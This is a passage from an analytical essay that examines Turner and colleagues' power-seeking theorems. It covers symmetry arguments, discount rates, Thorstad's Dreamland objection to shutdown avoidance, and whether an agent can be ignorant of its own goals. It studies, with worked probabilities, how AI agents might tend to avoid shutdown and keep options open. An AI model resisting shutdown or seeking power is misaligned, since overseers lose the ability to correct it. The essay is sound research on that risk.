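Turner and colleagues say the symmetry conditions of Proposition 6.9 are hard to satisfy. They are more hopeful about Theorem 6.13 because many reinforcement learning environments have repeated parts. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run outcomes divide into three similar groups.

### Irregular chance

Even the average-reward result can stop applying when transitions are random. Suppose an agent at J in the fork has a 9/10 chance of reaching the terminal state it picks and a 1/10 chance of reaching the other, while going left still leads to A for certain. Relabeling the states cannot turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the right no longer contains a copy of the left.

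Some orbits now favour left, such as the one with rewards of 0, 19 and 20. If A has 19, the agent's best option on the right is a 9/10 chance of 20, which is worth 18. Left is therefore better whenever A has 19 or 20, which is true in four of the six orders.

The effect on probabilities can still be small. If the three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the lowest and the highest. Right is always optimal when A has the lowest reward, and is optimal nine times in ten when A has the middle one. The total probability that right is optimal is 1/3 + (9/10 × 1/3) = 19/30, or about 0.63, compared with 0.67 without the slips.

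If going left led to A nine times in ten and otherwise to a new terminal state D, the copy would be restored, because exchanging A with B and D with C would turn the gamble on the left into one of those on the right. The problem therefore arises when the uncertainties don't match. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of future work, where they hope for results about sets of outcomes that are "almost similar". Two actions rarely have exactly matching uncertainties outside games and diagrams, so this limitation matters a good deal in practice.

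### More copies and retargetable decisions

Turner and colleagues also left open whether more symmetries make the tendency stronger, that is, whether having many different sets of exchanges that work guarantees more than having only one. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, an informal precursor to the published theorems, had claimed that if the symmetry occurs twice, the agent is at least twice as likely to keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli answered the question with their theorem about n permutations.

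These results rely on the decision procedure being retargetable. The procedure takes a setting as input, such as a reward function or a number. In the Pac-Man example, it is retargetable from ghost to fruit if some permutation turns every setting for which it favours the ghost into one for which it favours fruit. If n permutations do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in every orbit, it favours fruit for at least n/(n + 1) of the settings that give it a strict preference.

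Their larger example is the opening move of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player can move left, right, up or down, or jump. Suppose a procedure picks the action with the highest immediate reward. If that action is "down", swapping its reward with that of any of the other four actions makes the procedure pick the other action instead. So at least four fifths of the reward settings with a strict preference favour something other than "down".

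Additional symmetries strengthen the guarantee only if their results never coincide. In the five-state fork with average reward, 40 of the 120 members of an orbit with distinct rewards favour left. Exchanging A with B turns them into the 40 members in which B is the best terminal state. Exchanging the start with J as well gives each member a different partner, but the partners are the same 40 overall, so the two permutations together establish no more than one does alone. Likewise, a million symmetries could guarantee no more than an even split if they differ only in how they shuffle states that don't affect the choice.

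Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to training, treating retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. They argue that as reinforcement learning improves, changing the reward will change the resulting behaviour more reliably, so training will become more retargetable. That seems plausible, but designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them.

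The four-to-one ratio in *Montezuma's Revenge* also depends on the controller. If the controller had a second "down" button with its own reward, two of the six buttons would be "down" buttons and the ratio would be two to one, although the player could do nothing new.

### Splitting a state

States can multiply in the same way. Suppose that A in the fork is a room, and a more detailed model records which of k spots in the room the agent settles in. Each spot is now a terminal state with its own reward. With average reward and no ties, each of the k + 2 terminal states is equally likely to be best, and two of them are on the right. Going right is therefore optimal in

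2/(k + 2)

of cases. That is 2/3 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2 and 1/5 for k = 8. With two spots, each side contains a copy of the other. With more than two, the theorem favours going left. Splitting B or C would push the figure the other way.

If all k spots must instead have the same reward, there are only three values to arrange, one for the room, one for B and one for C. Going right is again optimal in 2/3 of cases, whatever k is.

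An agent that doesn't know its goals may not know which model is appropriate. Suppose there are eight spots, and the agent has credence q that the differences among them don't matter to it at all. Otherwise, it treats the ten terminal states as equally likely to be best. The probability that right is optimal is then

(q × 2/3) + ((1 − q) × 1/5),

which exceeds 1/2 only if q is greater than 9/14, or about 0.64. Any confidence that right is probably optimal thus depends on confidence about which distinctions could matter, and this is part of what the agent is ignorant of.

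The environment alone does not settle how many states there are. In an MDP, the present state has to contain whatever is needed to predict the next one. All k spots lead only to themselves, so merging them would lose nothing for prediction. But A, B and C also lead only to themselves, so the same standard would merge them into a single state. B and C differ in that a goal might rank one above the other. This difficulty is close to the familiar problem with the principle of indifference, but here it affects the list of states that the theorems take as given.

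### Dreamland

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* bases an objection on this sensitivity. Its example replaces the shutdown state in the two-room building with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By a simplified version of Proposition 6.9, most reward functions then make it optimal to enter Dreamland, at any discount rate.

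The paper presents this as a dilemma. A defender of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then offering them Dreamland instead of shutdown would be a simple technical remedy for the danger that they resist shutdown. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would recognise the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them similarly. The paper expresses considerable sympathy for this answer, but argues that it abandons the counting argument. If replacing one shutdown state with thousands of dream states makes little difference to what an agent does, then little follows from shutdown being a single state.

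Accepting the remedy weakens the defender's position less than it seems to. If a Dreamland of eight states replaces A in the fork, going right is still optimal for a fifth of possible goals. An agent with one of those goals would refuse to enter Dreamland, so the remedy is not an adequate safety measure.

The better reply, though, is that the agent would value the dream states alike, and that the defender can accept this and still count. The defender can group states that no plausible goal would tell apart, then count the groups. Dreamland and shutdown each become one group, while the rooms contain several, as long as plausible goals distinguish what happens there. This is the calculation in which the k spots share a reward and the figure returns to 2/3.

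The reply works, but the grouping relies on assumptions about goals, so the environment's structure alone no longer supports the conclusion. Those assumptions may be reasonable for someone predicting how an AI trained to do useful work in the world will behave. They are harder to justify for an agent with no idea what it values, since it might care a great deal about which sheep it counts.

### Goals about whole histories

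The most detailed description records everything the agent does and observes. Suppose the agent in the fork has two buttons and presses one at each of three steps. At the start, one button leads left and the other right. At J, one leads to B and the other to C. In a terminal state, both buttons do nothing. The agent can make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences of presses, and four of them start by going left.

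If each sequence of button presses can have its own utility, every sequence that goes left can be paired with one that goes right and differs only in the first press. Swapping the utilities within each pair turns a preference for left into a preference for right, and vice versa, so every orbit splits evenly. The tendency to keep options open disappears because the count treats useless button presses at A as different outcomes. If the record stopped when the agent reached a terminal state, there would be only three histories, two of them on the right, and going right would again be optimal in 2/3 of cases.

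If utility functions are defined over complete histories, any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the history the behaviour produces and 0 to every other. Even an agent that presses buttons according to a long list of coin tosses maximises such a function, although a description of the function would have to be about as long as the list. We therefore can't rule out any behaviour just by learning that an agent maximises some utility function over histories.

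A reward function is much more restrictive than a utility function over histories. It gives a state the same reward at a given step whatever buttons the agent pressed to get there, and the agent's total is the discounted sum of these rewards. All four histories on the left pass through the same states, so they must have the same total. The power-seeking theorems depend partly on this restriction, which excludes nearly all such utility functions.

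Whether the restriction is reasonable depends on where the goal comes from. Designers often specify rewards that depend on the current state or observation, because nobody can grade every possible history separately. A preference for simple goals might have a similar effect, since a simple goal ignores most of what a history records, but this is a conjecture that the theorems don't establish. An agent might also care about how it reached an outcome, such as whether it broke a promise. State rewards can represent this only if the modeller adds the broken promise to the state, which changes the list of states again.

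### Can options be ranked by power?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* looks for a more general result by dropping state rewards. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and has a utility function over at least three final outcomes. From each position in the tree, it can bring about certain lotteries (probability distributions over those outcomes). The paper examines whether positions can be ranked by power in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

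It represents unknown goals by a random agent whose utility function is drawn from an exchangeable prior. The prior gives every range of utility functions a nonzero probability, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent among all outcomes. Many distributions meet these conditions. A ranking is even weakly predictive only if, under every one of them, the random agent choosing between any two ranked positions is at least as likely to choose the higher one.

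The simplest ranking places one position above another if the first offers every lottery the second does and at least one more. A random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the first. If all the lotteries in the smaller set lie strictly inside the larger one, any agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes can improve on each of them by shifting a little probability towards an outcome it prefers. Such an agent therefore prefers the larger set, and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

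Survival fits this pattern, with some idealisation, because a surviving agent could do nothing and so bring about the same lottery that its destruction would have. Free information also fits, because the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it.

This kind of comparison still holds when the states are drawn differently. Suppose the fork had a path from J back to A. Going right would then keep A, B and C available, while going left would give only A. Splitting A into eight spots would add seven options to each side, but under average reward, going right would still be at least as good for every reward function. In the original fork, going right gives up A, so the two sides can be compared only by relabelling.

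The paper acknowledges that few real choices are this clear-cut, since most actions close something off. To cover more cases, it ranks one position at least as high as another if the first position's lotteries include a relabelled version of the second's. According to Proposition 3, a random agent is then at least as likely to choose the first position, but not necessarily more likely, even if that position offers additional lotteries. Suppose one position gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of outcomes A, B and C. Another lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The chance of C is always 1/6, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers A or B. The additional lottery helps only an agent that prefers B, and that agent would have chosen the second position anyway.

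As stated, however, Proposition 3 allows any relabelling, and the rotated gambles over A, B and C are a counterexample. Suppose nearly all the probability is split equally among three groups of utility functions, each close to one that gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the other two, and the small remainder is spread over all other utility functions. This satisfies the paper's conditions. Proposition 3 then implies that a random agent is equally likely to choose either gamble, but the agent actually chooses the second with probability close to 2/3. The proposition holds if the relabelling consists of exchanges, as in Turner and colleagues' definition. The paper's Proposition 4, which gives a strict result when the relabelled lotteries lie strictly inside the larger set, needs the same correction because its proof relies on Proposition 3.

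Proposition 5 shows that no such ranking can cover every pair of positions. In a three-outcome version of the paper's example, an agent chooses between two abilities. The first lets it rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

| Utilities of the three outcomes, in any order | Discard one | Boost one |
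|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that finds most outcomes good prefers discarding, to rule out the bad one, and an agent that finds most outcomes poor prefers boosting, to get the best chance of the good one. Rearranging the utilities in a row doesn't change which option the agent prefers, so the preferred option is the same throughout each orbit but differs between the two. Discarding is therefore the likelier choice if the distribution is concentrated near the first orbit, and boosting is likelier if it is concentrated near the second.

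A numerical measure such as POWER can rank the two abilities only because it is computed from a particular distribution of goals. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best, middle and worst outcomes average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so discarding is worth 0.625 on average and boosting 0.6. If instead exactly one outcome has a utility of 1 and the others have 0, boosting is worth more.

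The exception is absolute power, which the paper defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other option could serve any goal better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in their expected utility. According to the paper, the thesis should therefore be most predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining such power. It should be much less predictive for an agent with many competitors, because seeking power is then risky and may rule out other things the agent wants, such as a quiet life. Neither move in the fork comes near absolute power, since going left gives up B and C, and going right gives up A.

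## How does the discount rate change the count?

The counts for the fork so far are based on average reward, under which the agent's single step at J makes no difference. That step matters when the agent discounts future reward. Discounting lowers the probability that right is optimal, and in some orbits it makes left optimal for more reward functions than right.

### What has to match

Proposition 6.9, which compares actions at every discount rate, has a counterpart for states, Proposition 6.6 in Turner and colleagues. If the futures available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, then at every rate the state with the larger set has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to the fork because of the extra step at J, as the discounted time spent in each state shows:

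| State | Left | Right, then B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| J | 0 | γ |
| A | γ/(1 − γ) | 0 |
| B | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) |

The left column has two entries above zero and the right column has three, and relabelling the states cannot change that.

If we multiply every entry by 1 − γ, each column adds up to 1. As γ approaches 1, the scaled entries for the start and J shrink to 0, while those for A and B grow to 1. Swapping A and B then turns one record into the other. Proposition 6.12, Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 use these limiting shares of time, so they apply to many more environments, including the fork, but only at γ = 1. Of the three, only Proposition 6.12 ranks states by POWER.

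*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* concludes that in the two-room building, at any discount rate, most reward functions favour the right-hand room over the left-hand room, and the left-hand room over shutdown. The comparison between the rooms is correct. But the results that hold at every rate don't support the comparison with shutdown, because the agent has to pass through an entrance where it cannot stay to use the left-hand room, and there is no such step on the way to shutdown.

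Suppose that one of the building's eight states has a reward of −1 and the others have 0. If the bad state is shutdown, entering the left-hand room is optimal and shutting down is not. If the bad state is the left-hand entrance or the lower left corner, shutting down is optimal and entering the left-hand room is not, because the agent cannot use that room without visiting both. In the other five cases, both actions are optimal. So at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, shutting down is the better action in two cases and entering the room is better in one. With average reward, a single visit to a bad entrance does not lower the average, so each action is better in one case, which Theorem 6.13 allows.

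### The fork with discounting

Let a, b, c and j be the rewards at A, B, C and J. From the first step onwards, going left gives the agent a at every step, for a total of a/(1 − γ). Going right gives it j once and then the better of b and c forever, for a total of j + γ max(b, c)/(1 − γ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ makes them easier to compare:

- left is worth a;
- right is worth (1 − γ)j + γ max(b, c).

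Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that a is below any given number in that range is the number itself. The probability that right is optimal is therefore the average worth of going right. Since j averages 1/2 and the higher of b and c averages 2/3, this is

(1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

The probability rises from 1/2 at γ = 0 to 0.583 at γ = 0.5, 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and 2/3 at γ = 1. It is 1/2 at γ = 0 because the agent cares only about the next reward, and A and J are equally likely to have the higher one. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* gives the general rule that in deterministic environments with independent, identically distributed rewards, a completely impatient agent has no tendency to keep options open.

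### An orbit that favours left

Under this uniform prior, right is still more likely to be optimal at every rate above 0. The theorems use a stricter sense of "most", which requires right to do at least as well as left in every orbit.

Take the rewards −100, 0, 9, 10 and 11, and assign them to the five states in every possible order. At γ = 0.5, going right is worth the average of j and max(b, c). The 120 orders divide as follows:

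| Reward at A | Left is better | Right is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| 9 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| −100 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 50 | 8 |

If A has 11, left is always better, because no average of two other rewards can match it. If A has 10, right can at best tie. It does so in eight orders, because either 9 or 11 can be at J, the other can be at B or C, and −100 and 0 can fill the two remaining states in either order. If A has 9, right is better only when one of 10 and 11 is at J and the other is at B or C, which again gives eight orders. If A has 0, left is better only in the six orders with −100 at J. If A has −100, right is always better.

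Left wins this orbit because a bad reward at J spoils both options on the right. Left is better in all 24 orders with −100 at J and in 18 of the 24 with 0 there. Swapping the rewards at A and B no longer guarantees that right becomes better, because the swap leaves J as it was. An agent that is certain its rewards are these five numbers, but has no idea which state has which, should therefore think left more likely to be strictly better, by about 52% to 42%. (How much it stands to gain or lose in each case is a separate matter.)

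Other orbits favour right more strongly than they do under average reward. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, right is better when the 1 is at J, B or C, and left is better only when it is at A. Right is therefore better in three cases out of four at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, compared with a ratio of two to one under average reward. So at γ = 0.5, neither move is optimal for most reward functions in the theorems' sense.

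### How patient is patient enough?

As γ rises, the orbit with −100 in it gradually comes round to favouring right:

| Discount rate | Left is better | Right is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 50 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 74 | 0 |
| Average reward | 40 | 80 | 0 |

Turner and colleagues prove that for any one reward function, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely many times as γ rises towards 1, so it eventually stops changing. The value of γ at which it stops depends on the rewards. In this orbit, the last case to change has −100 at J, 10 at A and 11 at B or C. Right is better in that case when −100(1 − γ) + 11γ exceeds 10, which happens when γ is above 110/111, or about 0.991.

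Worse rewards at J push this threshold higher. With rewards of −1,000,000, −1,000, 9, 10 and 11, left is still better at γ = 0.99 in 66 of the 120 orders. These include all 24 orders with the lowest reward at J and 18 of the 24 with −1,000 there. Right is better in 48 of the other 72. For any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, two sufficiently bad rewards give left a majority in the same way, so no rate below 1 gives right a majority in every orbit.

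*Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) gives 0.99 as the usual discount rate γ for training agents on many simulated control tasks. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, although the tasks last 1,000. According to the paper, raising the rate to 0.999 to match their length rarely works well in practice. Common training settings therefore fall slightly short of the idealised case that theorems about average reward describe.

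Even as γ approaches 1, the optimal policies can differ from those that maximize average reward. If J has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the average reward is 0 whichever way the agent goes, so both directions are equally good by that standard. But going right is better at every discount rate between 0 and 1, because the agent then collects the reward at J once. Turner and colleagues leave the connection between the two standards to future work.

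### POWER and moves the agent can undo

POWER varies continuously with the discount rate, including at γ = 1, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1.

In the fork, the discount rate doesn't affect the POWER comparison. With uniform rewards, J has a POWER of 2/3 and A has 1/2 at every rate, because the POWER of J excludes the reward the agent collects while passing through J. When POWER is computed separately for each reward function in the orbit with −100, it is higher at J than at A in 80 of the 120 orders, even though going left is optimal in 62 of them at γ = 0.5.

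In other environments, changing the discount rate can reverse which of two states has more POWER. Suppose that from the first state, the agent chooses among three rooms, spends one step there and then enters the same terminal state whichever room it chose. From the second, it spends one step in a corridor and then chooses among three terminal states. With uniform rewards, the first state's POWER is 3(1 − γ)/4 + γ/2 and the second's is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4. The first state has more POWER when γ is below 1/2 and less when γ is above 1/2. Turner suggests in his thesis that greedy agents might accumulate short-term POWER and very patient agents long-term POWER.

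Patience also reduces the importance of moves that the agent can undo. Suppose that the agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction, and that all rewards lie between a minimum m and a maximum M. By Proposition 5.5, the POWER of the two states differs by at most

(1 − γ)(M − m).

The proof relies on the agent being able to move from the worse state to the better one in one step. Its reward on that step is at least m, so the POWER of the worse state is at least (1 − γ)m + γP, where P is the POWER of the better state. The gap is therefore at most (1 − γ)(P − m), which is at most (1 − γ)(M − m) because P cannot exceed M. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 0.5 at γ = 0.5, 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

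For a patient agent, large differences in POWER must therefore come from moves that it cannot easily undo. A and J in the fork differ in POWER by 1/6 at every discount rate because the agent cannot get from one to the other. At γ = 1, if the agent can stay where it is, no move can increase its POWER, since it could make the same move later without losing value, but some moves can still permanently reduce its POWER.

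The agent's patience also affects how easily it can undo a move. If returning takes k steps instead of one, the same argument limits the loss to (1 − γᵏ)(M − m). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a return journey of 100 steps raises the limit from 0.01 to 0.63, so the agent could lose a good deal by making a mistake that takes that long to correct.

### When the agent does not know its own patience

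An agent that doesn't know its reward function may not know its discount rate either, and may be unable to infer it from its choices. Turner and colleagues show how to convert a reward function for one rate into a reward function for another while keeping exactly the same policies optimal, as long as both rates are strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose that A has a reward of 3, B has 4, and the other states have 0. At γ = 0.9, going right is optimal because it is worth 3.6, compared with 3 for going left. At γ = 0.5, going right is worth 2 and going left is still worth 3, so left is optimal. The conversion from 0.9 to 0.5 gives rewards of 14.4 at the start, 16 at J, 15 at A, 20 at B and 0 at C. With these rewards, going right is worth 18 at γ = 0.5 and going left is worth 15, because the large reward at J offsets the heavier discounting of B. An agent that finds itself going right to B might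 therefore be patient, or it might be impatient and have a large reward at J.

The conversion also shows that varying the discount rate strictly between 0 and 1 changes how many of the reward functions in an orbit make each policy optimal, but not which policies can be optimal.

Uncertainty about patience matters more when the options are further away. Suppose the agent must spend T steps in a passage of T different states before choosing between B and C. The better of b and c then has a weight of γᵀ, and the rewards in the passage share the remaining 1 − γᵀ. With independent uniform rewards, the probability that right is optimal becomes 1/2 + γᵀ/6. For a passage of 100 steps, this is 0.561 at γ = 0.99 and almost exactly 1/2 at γ = 0.9. Adding more terminal states at the end raises the probability, but it cannot exceed 1/2 + γᵀ/2, which is 0.683 for this passage at γ = 0.99.

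If the agent is unsure of γ, and γ is independent of its rewards, it should use the average of γᵀ over the rates it considers possible, where T is the number of steps before the choice. For example, an agent might give equal credence to 0.5 and 0.99. With one step, the average is 0.745 and right is optimal with probability 0.624. With 100 steps, the average of γ¹⁰⁰ is 0.183 and the probability is 0.531. Nearly all of that 0.183 comes from the possibility that the agent is patient, with a γ of 0.99. Raising the average rate of 0.745 to the 100th power instead would give practically zero.

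An agent that does not know its discount rate must also choose a scale for comparing the stakes under different rates. A constant reward of 1 has a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99 but only 2 at γ = 0.5. If the agent compares these totals directly, the possibility that γ is high can dominate its decision. If it first multiplies each total by 1 − γ, both become 1. The choice of scale does not affect the decision when the rate is known, and the theorems give no reason to prefer either scale when it is unknown.

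## Whose ignorance do the theorems describe?

In the power-seeking theorems, an observer trying to predict what an agent will do has to guess the agent's patience and goal, neither of which the agent has to guess itself.

Turner and colleagues use a probability distribution over reward functions to represent "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", so the ignorance is the observer's. The observer may be about to deploy a system in a familiar environment without knowing the exact form of its reward, or may be reasoning about future systems whose details nobody knows yet. The theorems still apply if the observer knows the reward function exactly, because they compare it with its own rearrangements.

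POWER is also an average over agents that each know their goal. An agent that doesn't know its reward function has to choose a single policy and judge it by its average result over all the reward functions it might have.

An appendix to the same paper shows how much this matters in an environment with five terminal states. An agent that has not yet learned where its actions lead behaves at random, whatever its reward function. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, its average reward is 1/2, the mean of a single draw. Once it can find its way to three of the states, it gets the best of three draws, or 3/4 on average, and with all five it gets 5/6. This agent lacks knowledge of its environment. An agent that knows every route but not its reward function must also follow the same policy whatever its reward function is, so it too can expect only 1/2, however many terminal states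 it can reach.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, at one point describes the probabilities over reward functions as the agent's own credences. On that reading, POWER measures how well the agent expects to do under the large assumption that it will learn its reward function before it next acts.

Gallow distinguishes two probability distributions. Sia's covers what her acts might bring about, and ours covers what she might want. Sia always knows what she wants, and Gallow's argument about multi-stage decisions relies on this. In one of his examples, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's, which will be different. If she foresees her later choices, she compares today's prize with the best of the others. With ten prizes and the same distribution of possible utilities for each, an observer should be 90% confident that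 she will wait. If that distribution were instead Sia's own view of her desires, every prize would have the same expected utility, and she would have no reason to wait unless she expected to learn something.

Another of his examples shows that such a prediction can be bad advice. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1/6 chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one of her plans starts with the safe option, while many start with a round of roulette. Other things being equal, an observer who knows nothing about her desires should therefore expect her to play. Gallow uses the example to show that a tendency to keep choices open is not a tendency to stay alive. It would also be strange for someone unsure how much she values her life to play because most of her plans start that way.

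"Most agents would go right" is likewise a prediction about agents that know their goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also assesses such claims by how much they help to predict. An agent in the fork can even make the prediction about itself. If it is about to learn its reward function, and its prior is exchangeable and rules out ties, it can assign probability 2/3 to going right under average reward once it has learned it. But that probability doesn't determine what the agent should do if it has to move before learning its reward function.

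### Are the permutations inert?

Thorstad goes further and argues that permutations of an agent's values are "motivationally inert". His example uses the two-room building, where the agent can enter either room or shut down. The agent assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each corner of the left-hand room, 1 to each corner of the right-hand room, and 0 to the start and the two entrances. Its values are therefore (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), listed in the order shutdown, start, left-hand room, right-hand room.

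This agent will shut itself down. Swapping the values of shutdown and a right-hand corner gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), which favours the right-hand room. Swapping the values of shutdown and a left-hand corner gives (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), which favours the left-hand room. But the agent acts on the values it has, so neither swap affects what it does.

The whole orbit has 1,680 members. With average reward, they divide as follows (worked here):

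| Value of shutdown | Shutdown is better | A room is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 108 | 190 | 122 |
| 1 | 3 | 390 | 27 |
| 0 | 0 | 630 | 0 |
| Total | 321 | 1,210 | 149 |

If shutdown has the value 3, nothing in the rooms can match it. If shutdown has a value of 0, only two zeros are left for the three corners where the agent can stay, so at least one of those corners is better. A room is better than shutdown in 72% of the orbit, but the agent with Thorstad's original values still shuts down.

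Thorstad considers what he takes to be the most natural reply, that the agent may be lucky to want shutdown because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements. If so, many agents trained in similar ways will avoid shutdown. He answers that the model contains no training or value learning, so it can't show which arrangements could easily have come about.

He illustrates this with an old lady crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and a crime is the best option in 18 of them. The share that favours crime rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but he is no more likely to have turned out a criminal.

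As an objection to predictions about trained agents, this has force unless the observer can say how training selects values.

The objection changes when the agent itself doesn't know which arrangement is its own. The rearrangements are now hypotheses about what it values, and if it plans using its credences, their probabilities now affect the expected utility of everything it could do.

Thorstad's point about likelihood still holds. Someone who had lost track of her values would have evidence about them, such as her horror at the thought of robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would give her no new reason to suspect that she values crime. The agent needs a reason to treat the arrangements as equally likely, and their number does not provide one.

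Even with those grounds, the agent may have no motive to choose a crime. If all 24 arrangements are equally likely, each of the four acts has an expected value of (1 − 100 − 150 − 500)/4 = −187.25. A crime is best in three quarters of the arrangements, but an agent that will learn nothing more has no reason to prefer any act over the others.

### Not knowing one's own goal

Whether an agent can be ignorant of its own goal depends on where the goal comes from. If a utility function merely summarises the agent's preferences, the agent could apparently discover it by asking itself what it prefers, so it can sound incoherent to say that the agent doesn't know it.

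The clearest case is an AI whose designers give it a probability distribution over reward functions and a way to learn more. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study an agent that begins with a proxy objective, an imperfect stand-in for what its designers want, and learns the true objective later. They treat the true objective as a part of the situation the agent cannot yet observe. This is coherent because the agent has a fixed aim, to do well by the true objective, and incomplete information about what that requires. Turner et al. prove that the best policy trades off proxy reward against the ability to complete a range of future tasks.

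A person unsure what is worth wanting is harder to model, because it isn't obvious what would count as evidence. If she enjoys a month of medical training, she may have learned that medicine is worth pursuing, or only that the month was pleasant. A commenter on the online essay *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* raises a similar difficulty for machines. To learn from an observation, an agent needs to know how probable the observation would be under each utility function. The commenter says these probabilities are not facts about the world, so designers cannot ensure that they choose them correctly. A person's values may also depend partly on what she decides to care about, which would leave her less to discover.

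A third kind of agent already has a goal but has not inspected it. A more reflective version of the CoinRun agent, for example, might not know whether it valued the coin or the end of the level. If its goal controls its behaviour directly, its beliefs about that goal affect only its predictions about itself, and Thorstad's objection applies almost unchanged. Its ignorance affects its choices only if it uses those beliefs to plan.

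### Is the average the real goal?

A common objection is that an agent with several possible goals simply has their average as its goal. Suppose it has credence pᵢ in each utility function Uᵢ. The expected utility of an act is then

Σ pᵢ E[Uᵢ] = E[Σ pᵢ Uᵢ],

where E is the average over the act's possible results. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the act for an agent that is certain its utility function is the weighted average. *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* makes this argument for any agent that expects no future observation to change its credences. However uncertain such an agent is, it behaves as if it knew its goal.

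The equation assumes that an act has the same probable results whichever goal is true. That assumption fails if the agent will learn about its goal and act on what it learns, because its later actions then depend on which goal is true.

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), an anonymous paper from a research competition, illustrates this with a version of the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck permanently. Each box has to reach a target of its own colour, but the game hides some boxes' colours for the first two steps. In the paper's demonstration, a small trained agent stops beside one of these boxes and waits for its colour to appear.

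Suppose the box is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and putting it on the target of the same colour earns a reward of 1. Under the average goal, each target is worth 1/2, so an agent with that fixed goal gains nothing by waiting. An agent that will see the colour can wait two steps and then choose the right target. Waiting is worth γ² and pushing at once is worth 1/2, so the agent should wait if γ is above about 0.71. We can still describe this agent as having a single goal, to put the box on the matching target, but that goal is not the average of wanting the box on the yellow target and wanting it on the blue one.

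Averaging also requires a common scale. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a goal that ranks B above A by 1 unit, and 0.1 in a goal that ranks A above B by 5. B wins by 0.9 to 0.5. Doubling every number in the second utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but A now wins by 1.0 to 0.9. Counting how many goals rank each option higher avoids this problem because it ignores the size of the differences.

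### Three information conditions

*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* suggests that an agent's caution comes from how much it expects to learn about its utility function, measured by how far it expects its credences to move. This improves on measuring uncertainty alone, but timing also matters. If A, B and C are equally likely to be the best state in the fork, finding out which is best provides log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information whenever the agent learns it, but the agent can't use any of it after settling in a terminal state.

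It is therefore more useful to classify goal-ignorant agents by what they know at each choice:

| Condition | Before the first move | At J | After settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learns | prior only | prior only | prior only |
| Learns before choosing | prior only | its reward function | its reward function |
| Learns by trying | prior only | prior only | the reward of the state it entered |

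An agent that never learns has to choose between B and C using the credences it started with. The average-goal objection is correct about this agent.

An agent that learns before choosing doesn't know how B and C compare when it makes its first move, but it does by the time it reaches J. The Sokoban agent is in this position when it waits. The agents in the power-seeking theorems know their reward functions even before the first move.

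An agent that learns by trying discovers how much it values a state only by entering it. In the original fork, it learns this too late to switch, because it can never leave B or C. If B and C each had a path back to J, the agent could try one and then move to the other.

In his thesis, Turner also considers a human who has a fixed probability at each step of telling the agent its true reward function. If that probability is 10%, the agent has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of being told within ten steps. More steps before the choice between B and C would thus make the agent more likely to know its goal in time, but discounting would reduce the value of that choice at the start.

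## What are options worth to an agent that does not know its goals?

An agent that has to act before it knows its reward function can still compare actions by expected value. It can plan as if one reward function, drawn from its prior, will apply to everything it does. The expected value an option adds depends on what the agent will know by the time it can use the option.

### Options without learning

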